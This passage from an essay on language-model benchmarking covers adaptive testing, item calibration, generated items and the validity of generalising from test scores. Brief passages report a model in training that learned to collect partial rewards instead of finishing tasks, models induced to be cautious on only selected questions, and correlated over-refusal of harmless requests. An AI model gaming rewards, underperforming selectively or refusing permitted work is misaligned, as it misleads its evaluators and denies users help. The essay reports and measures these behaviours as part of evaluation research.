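where x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the sum runs over the items used. Each P depends on θ, so a computer solves the equation by successive approximation. The estimate rises to 0.49, which makes C the most informative item. The model gets C wrong and the estimate falls to 0.25.

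Item A comes next. D's difficulty is much closer to the estimate, but D discriminates too poorly to be worth asking. The model gets A right, which raises the estimate only to 0.33 because the model already had an 87 percent chance of answering correctly.

The standard error falls from 1 to 0.82, 0.68 and then 0.64 over the three answers. With a larger bank, the test could keep choosing items with difficulties close to the ability estimate. If every item matched the model's ability and had a discrimination of 1.5, the test would need 18 items to reach a standard error of 0.3.

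### How many items adaptive tests save

Early applications to language models, such as tinyBenchmarks in 2024, used item response theory to pick one short test of about 100 items for every model. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, let the items vary with the model. They calibrated six established benchmarks on 102 models, then tested six other models at many points during their training. To judge the scores, they checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that targets the same ability. These are the average errors, in rank positions:

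| Items per benchmark | Random items, percentage score | Random items, ability score | Adaptive items, ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

More than half of the improvement came from the scoring method, which also works with random items. Adaptive selection mattered more for stability. With 100 items, an index of how much scores fluctuated between successive points in training was 19.8 for percentage scores, 17.8 for ability scores on random items and 6.1 for the adaptive test. The adaptive test also avoided faulty questions, since an item with a wrong stored answer usually does a poor job of separating stronger models from weaker ones. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, a random 100-item test contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, while an adaptive one contained 0.01.

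Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calibrated five benchmarks on more than 3,000 models and stopped each test once the standard error was small enough. On HellaSwag, where models choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, the tests used an average of 41 of the 5,600 items.

Most of this reduction of over 99 percent comes from using a sample at all, rather than from choosing the items adaptively. When Li and colleagues used the 41 answers to estimate a model's percentage score on the whole benchmark, they were off by 2.0 points on average. A random sample of 100 items was off by 2.4 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, 48 adaptive items did slightly worse than 100 random ones (2.3 points against 2.1). Adaptive selection therefore roughly halved the number of items needed compared with a simple random sample.

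Adaptive testing seems to shorten safety benchmarks even more. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) studied six of these benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. Wherever an adaptive test could reproduce the full ranking with a correlation above 0.90, it used at most a fifth of the items. For AIR-Bench 2024, about six of the 5,694 items were enough. But the researchers ranked only ten models at a time, and models that differ widely are easy to rank.

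### One ability or several

An adaptive test can draw items only from its bank, and each model answers only a small part of that bank. A model that answers 41 HellaSwag items hasn't attempted the other 5,559. Its score applies to those items only if success on every item in the bank depends on the same ability, which psychologists call the assumption of unidimensionality.

Choosing items to suit the model can go wrong. Suppose a bank has 200 knowledge questions and 200 planning questions, and each kind has equal numbers at difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The knowledge questions have a discrimination of 2 and the planning questions have a discrimination of 1. In every model used for calibration, knowledge and planning ability were equal, because larger models were better at both. A single ability, θ, therefore explains their answers as well as two would.

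Now a new model arrives with a knowledge ability of 2 and a planning ability of −1, and takes a 30-item adaptive test. A well-matched knowledge question has about 0.8 to 1 unit of information, while a planning question can never have more than 0.25. The test therefore asks nothing but knowledge questions and settles on an ability of about 2. From this we would predict the following results on the whole bank:

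| Questions | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 87% | 87% |
| Planning | 81% | 33% |
| All 400 | 84% | 60% |

The prediction of 84 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, so it looks precise. Thirty random questions would give a standard error of about 9 points, but about 15 of them would be planning questions, and the score would be right on average.

Checking the calibration data wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the one-ability model fits those data perfectly. The new model's answers wouldn't look odd either, since they all concern knowledge. Ten planning questions would be enough to reveal it, because we would expect about eight right answers and get about three. Human exams often have quotas for each subject for this reason, and Li and colleagues recommend them for language models too. But quotas work only for categories that somebody has thought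 of. Adding some random items to every adaptive test would offer some protection against missing weaknesses in other categories.

How often real models break the assumption seems to depend on what the bank contains. Abilities on ordinary benchmarks tend to rise together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) fitted one ability per model across 22 datasets. They then tested their statistical model on pairs of answers left out of the fitting, one right and one wrong, and it gave the right answer the higher chance of success 83 percent of the time. Fitting a separate ability for each dataset raised this only to 87 percent. However, they found that much of this accuracy came from differences in question difficulty, so the comparison could easily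 miss a second ability.

This assumption often fails on safety tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested 192 models on eight benchmarks. A single factor fitted poorly and explained 47 percent of the variation in the models' abilities, while three factors explained 77 percent. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so their ability was lower on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests (a correlation of −0.67 to −0.77). Truthfulness was almost unrelated to how readily models refused. A single measure of "safety ability" would hide these differences.

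Even one benchmark can mix abilities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) rejected a single factor for HarmBench in favour of three, one each for its standard, contextual and copyright questions. The Allen Institute for AI's *BenchMIRT* (2026), an analysis of 16 benchmarks, similarly found that the copyright questions were much less related to safety than the others. It also found that scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, mostly followed general reasoning ability. But a single factor can be enough for some safety tests. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found strong support for a single factor on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, and borderline support on another multilingual benchmark.

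Ai2 found two main abilities, safety and reasoning, but cautions that a different set of benchmarks could produce different abilities. A statistical analysis can't find an ability that none of the items require.

Cleaning a bank can also remove the evidence of a second ability. Li and colleagues discarded items whose results correlated below 0.1 with the models' total scores. This removes many faulty questions, but it would also discard a good question about an ability unrelated to the rest of the bank.

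### When newer models differ from the calibration models

Item values describe how a particular group of models behaved. As models change, the values can go out of date, a problem known as calibration drift.

A fixed calibration is especially weak for the hardest items. If none of the calibration models solved an item, the data show that it is hard but not how hard. Hofmann and colleagues point out that a model stronger than all the calibration models will quickly reach these items, and a fixed calibration can't distinguish between their difficulties. They recommend updating the calibration regularly.

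Li and colleagues measured drift by calibrating school science questions on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and testing 322 later ones. With their strictest stopping rule, the average error in estimated ability was 0.084 when they split the models at random and 0.126 when they split them by release date. The error in the estimated percentage score rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points. Most of the calibration therefore carried over, at least for models released soon afterwards.

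*RIDE* (2025), a study of mathematics problems, found that adding five models to the 35 used for calibration hardly changed how the problems ranked by difficulty. This is weak evidence against drift, because 35 of the 40 models in the new calibration were also in the old one.

Drift can also affect some difficulty levels more than others. In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 66 models on 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, using the contest organisers' difficulty labels. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems, then compared its predicted and actual results on the hard ones. Models released from September 2024 onwards, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, solved about 25 percent of the hard problems, whereas the pattern among older models predicted 18 percent.

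An adaptive test gives strong models mostly hard items, so one calibrated on older models would overrate newer models on easy and medium problems. The effect was modest. In separate data on how long tasks take people, Meng and colleagues found that a single rising ability explains most of the apparent shift towards harder tasks.

Selection can make calibration errors worse, because the test picks items with high estimated discrimination, and some of those estimates are high by luck. The same thing happens when someone keeps the best of twenty versions of a model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated the same items on two separate halves of their models. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28 percent of it in the other half on AdvBench and 38 percent on HarmBench. Adding assumptions that pull extreme values towards the average raised these figures to 68 and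 76 percent.

Calibration also needs many models. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, compared ways of picking a short fixed test, often with only 30 calibration models. They report that metabench, a method based on item response theory, tended to do poorly in these conditions because it needs more models to fit well. The need for many models makes drift harder to correct, since a new generation may contain too few to calibrate on by itself.

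### Items that nobody has answered yet

A generator could supply an adaptive test with unlimited new items, which would also protect the test from leaks. But an item's difficulty has to be known before the test can use it, and no model has answered a new item. Giving each one to dozens of models first would be expensive and could leak it.

Truong and colleagues instead trained a program to predict a question's difficulty from its text. They then trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty, rewarding it when the predicted difficulty was close to the target. For each request, the model writes 64 candidates, and the software keeps the one whose predicted difficulty is closest to the target. The average gap between prediction and target was about 0.15 on the ability scale.

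This figure measures agreement with the predictor, which could be wrong. Picking the best of 64 may favour questions that the predictor misjudges. If the predictor overestimates the difficulty of every question in a test by 1, the model's estimated ability will also be too high by about 1, and asking more questions won't correct the error.

Truong and colleagues therefore also tested 35 real models on 2,000 generated questions. They calibrated the generated questions on 27 models' answers, then estimated the other eight models' abilities separately from the original and the generated questions. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.81, which is encouraging, but with eight models the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.96. Because the generated questions had been calibrated on real models' answers, this check shows that they were usable, but not that their predicted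 difficulties were accurate enough without calibration.

For human exams, *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) reduces this risk by treating a difficulty predicted from an item's text as a starting estimate and revising it as test-takers' answers come in. A popular exam has a steady supply of test-takers, but only a few dozen important new language models may appear in a year.

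### Checking the fit and enlarging the bank

Supporters of adaptive testing can fairly reply that its assumptions are easier to test than those behind an ordinary percentage score. A percentage also combines different abilities, but readers can't tell that from the score. Item response theory makes predictions about individual answers, so researchers can see when those predictions fail. Li and colleagues found an acceptable or good fit on all five of their benchmarks but a very poor one for tinyBenchmarks, which estimated up to 15 abilities from only 395 models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a poor fit for a single safety factor, which shows that such checks can lead researchers to reject the assumption.

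Researchers can also check whether an individual model has an unlikely pattern of answers, such as failing easy items but passing hard ones, even if its total score is ordinary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be extra cautious on only some questions in a safety test. Their check caught at least 80 percent of these cases, with a threshold that would wrongly flag 10 percent of normal models. In the knowledge and planning example, the same check would work on a random set of questions but not on the 30 the adaptive test chose.

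Adaptive tests can also use a larger item bank and account for several abilities. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, did both. They used 109,564 items from 163 tasks and a statistical model that combines a general ability with three more specific ones. After a new model had answered 16 adaptively chosen items, they could predict its score on 112 tasks it hadn't attempted, with an average error below 7 points.

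This is good evidence that a few abilities account for much of the variation between models on existing benchmarks. But the 112 tasks were new only to the model being tested. Other models had already answered every item in them, and Krumdick and colleagues used those answers to estimate which abilities each item requires and how difficult it is. They could not do this for a kind of task that no model has attempted.

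## The argument that the problem only moves, premise by premise

Every changing test described so far has a part that stays the same from one run to the next, such as its templates, its list of contest websites, its instructions to writers or its item bank. The relocation claim turns this observation into a general argument:

1. Every test procedure has a finite specification.
2. That specification fixes which tasks can appear and how often.
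3. No such specification bounds the tasks that a general system may face.
4. A score supports conclusions only about tasks drawn the way the test draws them.

If all four premises are true, no such procedure measures general ability, even if it never repeats an item. The first premise is hard to dispute, since a generator is a finite program and the rules of a live test fit in a document. The other three need closer examination.

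### Does the specification fix the tasks?

A finite specification can produce infinitely many tasks. This grammar has only two rules:

sentence → "the dog barked"

sentence → "Ann thinks that" + sentence

The second rule can apply to its own result, so the grammar produces "Ann thinks that the dog barked", "Ann thinks that Ann thinks that the dog barked" and so on without end. A short program can therefore make an unlimited number of items.

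But the infinite supply helps less than it seems to, because a finite number of sentences make up nearly all of the test. Suppose the program chooses between the two rules by tossing a coin. The chance that a sentence contains at least k Anns is then (1/2)^k, so fewer than one sentence in a million has 20 or more, and the 20 shortest sentences make up over 99.9999 percent of the test. The probabilities of any infinite list of items have to add up to 1, so some finite part of the list, though possibly an enormous one, must account for at least 99 percent of what the test produces.

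Unlimited support also doesn't answer a complaint about which kinds of task are present. None of the grammar's sentences is a question or mentions a cat. The openness objection is such a complaint. Raji and colleagues call the tasks in general benchmarks "samples of convenience". They cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's observation that many researchers had tried to build the best classifier of irises or mushrooms, without any apparent effect on botany or mycology. Generating unlimited new iris examples would not have answered that criticism.

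Tests that take items from the outside world or from human writers are a better counterexample to the second premise. LiveCodeBench's rules specify which contest sites to draw from but don't determine next month's problems, and nobody could have deduced the question about the rugby crowd and the goose from the instructions for *Adversarial NLI*.

Even people who try to repeat a procedure exactly may end up with different tasks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how a team rebuilt ImageNet's test set by following the original method of collecting photographs. Existing models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new images. The gap was smaller for newer and more accurate models, whereas overfitting to the old test set should have widened it over the years. The team attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had collected the images, which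 the written method had left open.

The second premise is therefore false as stated, but a weaker version is true, namely that every specification rules out some tasks. LiveCodeBench, for example, will never include a negotiation, however inventive the contest setters are. The weaker version is enough for the argument, because the openness objection requires only that some kinds of task are missing.

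The third premise needs a similar correction. Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence includes every computable task, so a specification can in principle leave nothing out. But the measure gives most tasks almost no weight, and people disagree about what the weights should be. The premise also matters only for claims about general ability. A hospital that wants a system to draft discharge letters, for example, can describe the range of letters fairly well.

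### Conclusions that go beyond the sample

The fourth premise seems too strong, because all measurement uses a finite number of observations to draw conclusions about cases that nobody has observed. A driving examiner watches someone for 40 minutes on a few local roads, and the licence then allows that person to drive at night and in snow. A chemist melts a few grams of tin and reports a melting point for all tin. Neither practice would make sense if test results supported conclusions only about cases sampled in the same way as those in the test.

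The mere possibility that a measurement misleads is not enough to discredit it, because that would discredit every measurement. A defender of the premise might say that a model could pass everything a test can produce and fail everything else. That is logically possible, but it is also logically possible that one lump of tin melts at a different temperature from all the others.

A good reply is that these inferences need different kinds of support. A pollster needs a defined population and a random way of choosing people from it, but no explanation of why they vote as they do. The chemist has no random sample of the world's tin, but has a theory that explains why one pure piece behaves like another. The driving examiner has no random sample of roads and no exact theory of driving, but officials can check whether people who do well on the test later have fewer accidents.

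The fourth premise is therefore true when we infer from sampling alone. To draw conclusions about other tasks, we need either a theory of why success on the test should carry over to them or a record showing that it does.

Records of this kind are less dependable for AI models than for people. A driving test can stay predictive for decades because new drivers are much like earlier ones. AI developers can change their training methods within months, so a pattern found in older models may not hold for the next generation. The kind of failure the critic imagines has also happened. Models that had learned to solve many of ARC's grid puzzles scored below 1 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 games at release.

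### How much evidence a claim needs

Psychologists and exam boards have worked on this problem for about a century under the name of validity. Shepard (2016) reports in *Evaluating test validity* that the professional standards for American educational testing define validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. By this definition, it makes little sense to ask whether a benchmark is valid until someone states how its scores are meant to be interpreted.

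In the 1980s, the psychologist Samuel Messick brought together earlier ideas about validity and treated validation as a scientific inquiry into what scores mean, drawing on many kinds of evidence. Shaw and Crisp, who work on school exams at Cambridge, note in *Reflections on a framework for validation* (2015) that Messick seemed to require every kind of evidence for every test, which would make validation endless. Kane proposed a more manageable approach in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). The examiner states the claim, lists the steps and assumptions that lead from the answers to the claim, and then checks whether they are plausible. A modest claim needs less evidence than an ambitious one.

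Kane also distinguishes two sets of tasks. The "universe of generalisation" contains the tasks that the test might reasonably have included, while the "target domain" contains all the tasks to which the ability is relevant. For a school geography exam, the universe is everything the syllabus covers, and the target domain also includes tasks in university courses and jobs. Kane uses "generalisation" for the step from a score to the universe, and "extrapolation" for the step from the universe to the target domain.

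A generator's universe of generalisation is its support, weighted by the probability of each item. Fresh draws make generalisation very secure but do nothing for extrapolation. Suppose a model gets 95 percent of the sums from the addition program right:

| Claim | What else has to be true | Do more sums from the program help? |
|---|---|---|
| It will get about 95% of the program's next sums right | The test's sums were random and new to the model | Yes |
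| It can add up an invoice | It can find the numbers in a document and deal with decimals | No |
| It is good at mathematics | In models like this one, skill at addition goes with other mathematical skills | No |

A test can support one claim about its target domain but not another. Freiesleben and Zezulka review the evidence on whether ImageNet results carry over to other collections of photographs. Accuracy often falls sharply, even on very similar images, but the ranking of models stays much the same. One study of 16 models found that their ImageNet ranking was almost perfectly preserved on other image-classification tasks. ImageNet scores are therefore good evidence that one model classifies photographs better than another, but poor evidence of how accurate either will be on a different collection.

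Claims about an ability such as reasoning are harder to support. Freiesleben and Zezulka would also require a theory that explains what the ability is and how it relates to other abilities, along with test items that reflect the theory. They note that decades of research on human cognition show how difficult this is.

### What if the organisers publish everything except the items?

To separate these claims, suppose the organisers of a test publish the whole procedure but keep the random seeds and future items secret. Developers then train their models on as much practice material as they can make. Would a high score still mean what it did before?

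A score still supports a narrow claim, such as that a model can sort lists of a certain length, but it may no longer support a wider one. A pupil who does well on a vocabulary test without preparing has probably read a lot, while one who was given the word list in advance may only have learned those words.

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, carried out an experiment that gives some idea of the size of this effect. They trained an open Chinese model on 363 office tasks, which involved spreadsheets, calendars, web browsing and similar tools. They then tested it on 40 other tasks from the same collection and on five outside benchmarks:

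| Test | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks from the same collection | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon (office and other tool use) | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 |

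The gains on the outside benchmarks average 5.4 points, less than a third of the 17.5-point gain on the collection's own tasks. The largest outside gain was on Toolathlon, which had inspired the training tasks and shared some of their software. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, and the 17.5-point gain comes from solving 11 tasks instead of 4, so its standard error is roughly 8 points. Still, treating that gain as a measure of general improvement would probably overestimate the improvement.

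Mehta and colleagues explain that new tasks from the same collection share many features with the training tasks, including the tools and how the software scores the results. A model can learn to exploit these features. An early version of the experiment gave rewards for parts of a task, and the model learned to collect those rewards instead of finishing the task.

However, some of what the model learned was useful elsewhere. Its SWE-Bench Pro score rose even though none of the training tasks involved software engineering. It ran a formal test in 73 percent of its attempts at these problems, up from 38 percent before training. So practising for a published procedure can improve a model more widely, though by less than its score on that procedure suggests. (All these results come from a single training run.)

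The effect of publication would differ between designs. A developer with C-test ONE's themes and instructions could produce millions of practice sequences and train a model on them. The evidence that the test's scores agree with a broad index of other benchmarks comes from models released before the test, so someone would have to check that agreement again on models trained this way.

Most live benchmarks already publish their procedures, and years of old contest problems are available for practice. A high score on the next contest still means that a model is good at contest problems. Forecasting tests should hold up better because their answers don't exist yet, although a developer could learn how often the answer to each question template is yes. That would help with a question about share prices but not with one about an unusual election.

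With adversarial collection, the result depends on which model the writers try to fool. If the test consists of questions that an older model got wrong, developers can train on similar questions, and the experiments with BERT suggest that this often makes a model worse at other things. If the writers instead try to fool the newly trained model, they can look for whatever its training missed, so publishing the instructions helps the developer much less.

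Publishing how questions are chosen could weaken an adaptive test more than a random one. In the bank described earlier, knowledge questions discriminate better than planning questions. If the organisers published the selection rule and the values for each kind of question, a developer could work out that the test would contain only knowledge questions, and then neglect the model's planning. The developer would not benefit from this if the test were a random sample from the same bank.

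The ARC Prize Foundation's method of replacing whole formats holds up best, at least at first. Developers can't practise on a format that nobody has invented yet, so publishing the method would hardly affect the first scores on the next version.

A score therefore keeps its wider meaning to the extent that the published procedure leaves important choices open. A random seed determines only the details of an item, but a writer or designer can still choose what kind of problem to set.

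### Predicting success from what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that results can extend beyond a test's own design. Its approach suggests a way around the openness objection. The unlimited range of tasks a model could face may require only a limited set of abilities. If a new task combines familiar demands in a new way, we could predict a model's performance on it from tests of those demands.

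Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for rating what an item requires. Eleven concern thinking skills, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five concern areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual an item is and how long it takes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated every item from 0 to 5 on each scale. Six levels on 18 scales allow about 100 trillion combinations of ratings.

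The levels are meant to have the same meaning on every scale. Roughly speaking, an item is at level L if a random group of 10^L people has a 95 percent chance of including someone who can solve it. At level 3, the group has 1,000 people. If a share p of people can solve the item, then

1 − (1 − p)^1000 = 0.95,

which makes p about 0.003, or three people in a thousand. Each further level makes such people ten times rarer.

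In practice this is only a rule of thumb. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Sally–Anne puzzle, about a girl who doesn't know that someone has moved her marble, might be at level 4 for understanding other minds. By the rule, only about three people in 10,000 could solve it, yet most children can by about age five. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to set the levels more reliably by estimating what share of the world's population would get each item right.

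A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, calculated only from items that make no higher demand on any other scale. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. This figure doesn't depend on how other models did, as it would in item response theory. The scales can also rate a task that no model has attempted, which the adaptive method of Krumdick and colleagues could not do.

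The study tested 15 models on 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor to estimate the chance of success on an item from its 18 ratings and how hard its answer was to guess. They compared this with two predictors that used the text of the question. One was a small language model trained to make the same estimate, and the other used an average of numerical codes for the words.

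The table shows the chance that a predictor gives a higher rating to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The averages give more weight to stronger models.

| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Items from withheld tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
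| Items from withheld benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Predictions from the demand ratings lost the least accuracy on unfamiliar material, while those from the word averages did slightly worse than guessing on withheld benchmarks. This is good evidence against the fourth premise as stated, because results on some benchmarks helped predict success on others withheld from the predictor.

But the predictions got worse as the material became less familiar, especially for some of the strongest models. The figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on withheld benchmarks for OpenAI's o1, and from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues think that a collection of items covering more combinations of demands could close most of this gap, though they haven't yet shown this.

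*Nature* published a version of the study in 2026. Microsoft's article about it, *ADeLe*, reports about 88 percent accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. In the 2025 version, the figures for these two models, measured as in the table above, are 0.88 and 0.87 on new items from familiar tasks and 0.83 and 0.82 on withheld benchmarks. The publicised figure may therefore describe the easier test, which uses new items from familiar tasks.

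The withheld material was also fairly similar to the rest. A withheld task could be the physics section of an exam whose chemistry section was in the training data. Fourteen of the 20 benchmarks come from three larger collections, so a withheld benchmark could also come from the same collection as some of the others. All the items are text questions with definite answers. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks that require long answers or have several good ones, and dropped about 12 percent of the remaining items because two language models didn't clearly agree on how to mark GPT-4o's answers.

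The study therefore shows extrapolation from some exam-like questions to others. It doesn't show whether the same scales would predict how well a model runs a project or calms an angry customer. Only about 300 items tested understanding of other minds, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their scales don't cover navigation, images or robots.

Later work has begun to apply the scales to jobs. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) points out that the ability profiles describe a model alone, not an agent equipped with software. If a program keeps track of what is happening in the background, for example, the model doesn't have to. How much a job demands of a model can therefore depend on its tools, much as ARC-AGI-3 scores depended on the harness. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for also measuring models' propensities,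 since what a model can do may differ from what it tends to do.

A supporter of the relocation claim could reply that the fixed part is now the list of 18 scales. If a task requires something that none of them measures, such as sticking to a plan for several weeks, the ratings will miss it. That is true, but the results can reveal the gap. If models repeatedly fail tasks whose rated demands are well within their abilities, researchers have reason to look for a missing scale. A percentage score on a generated test provides no similar evidence about tasks the generator doesn't cover.

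### A strong and a weak form of the claim

The strong form of the relocation claim, that changing the items gains nothing, is false, if only because new items make memorised answers nearly useless. The weak form is that testers who want to support a broad claim must vary the test's design as well as its items.

The weak form follows from the same statistics that made templates more valuable than items. Suppose a model's success rate varies from one test design to another with a standard deviation of τ, and we test it on m designs chosen at random. However many items each design produces, the standard error of the average score is at least

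τ/√m.

If τ is 20 points, the standard error is at least 20 points with one design and at least 5 points with 16.

Nobody has a list of all possible designs to sample from at random. Existing benchmarks are a biased sample, because designers prefer tasks that software can mark. A rule for inventing new designs would also have a finite specification, so the relocation argument could be made again about that rule.

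Limiting the claim stops this regress. If a company wants to know whether a model can handle its accounts, it can list the main kinds of accounting work and test the model with several designs for each, without settling which designs would represent every possible task.

For claims about general ability, a record of successful predictions is the best available substitute for a random sample. Researchers would forecast how models would do on a new kind of test before seeing any results, and other people would design the test without knowing how the forecasts work. Withholding existing benchmarks, as Zhou and colleagues did, is a weaker version of this procedure. The ARC-AGI results suggest that such forecasts would be better at ranking models than at predicting their scores.
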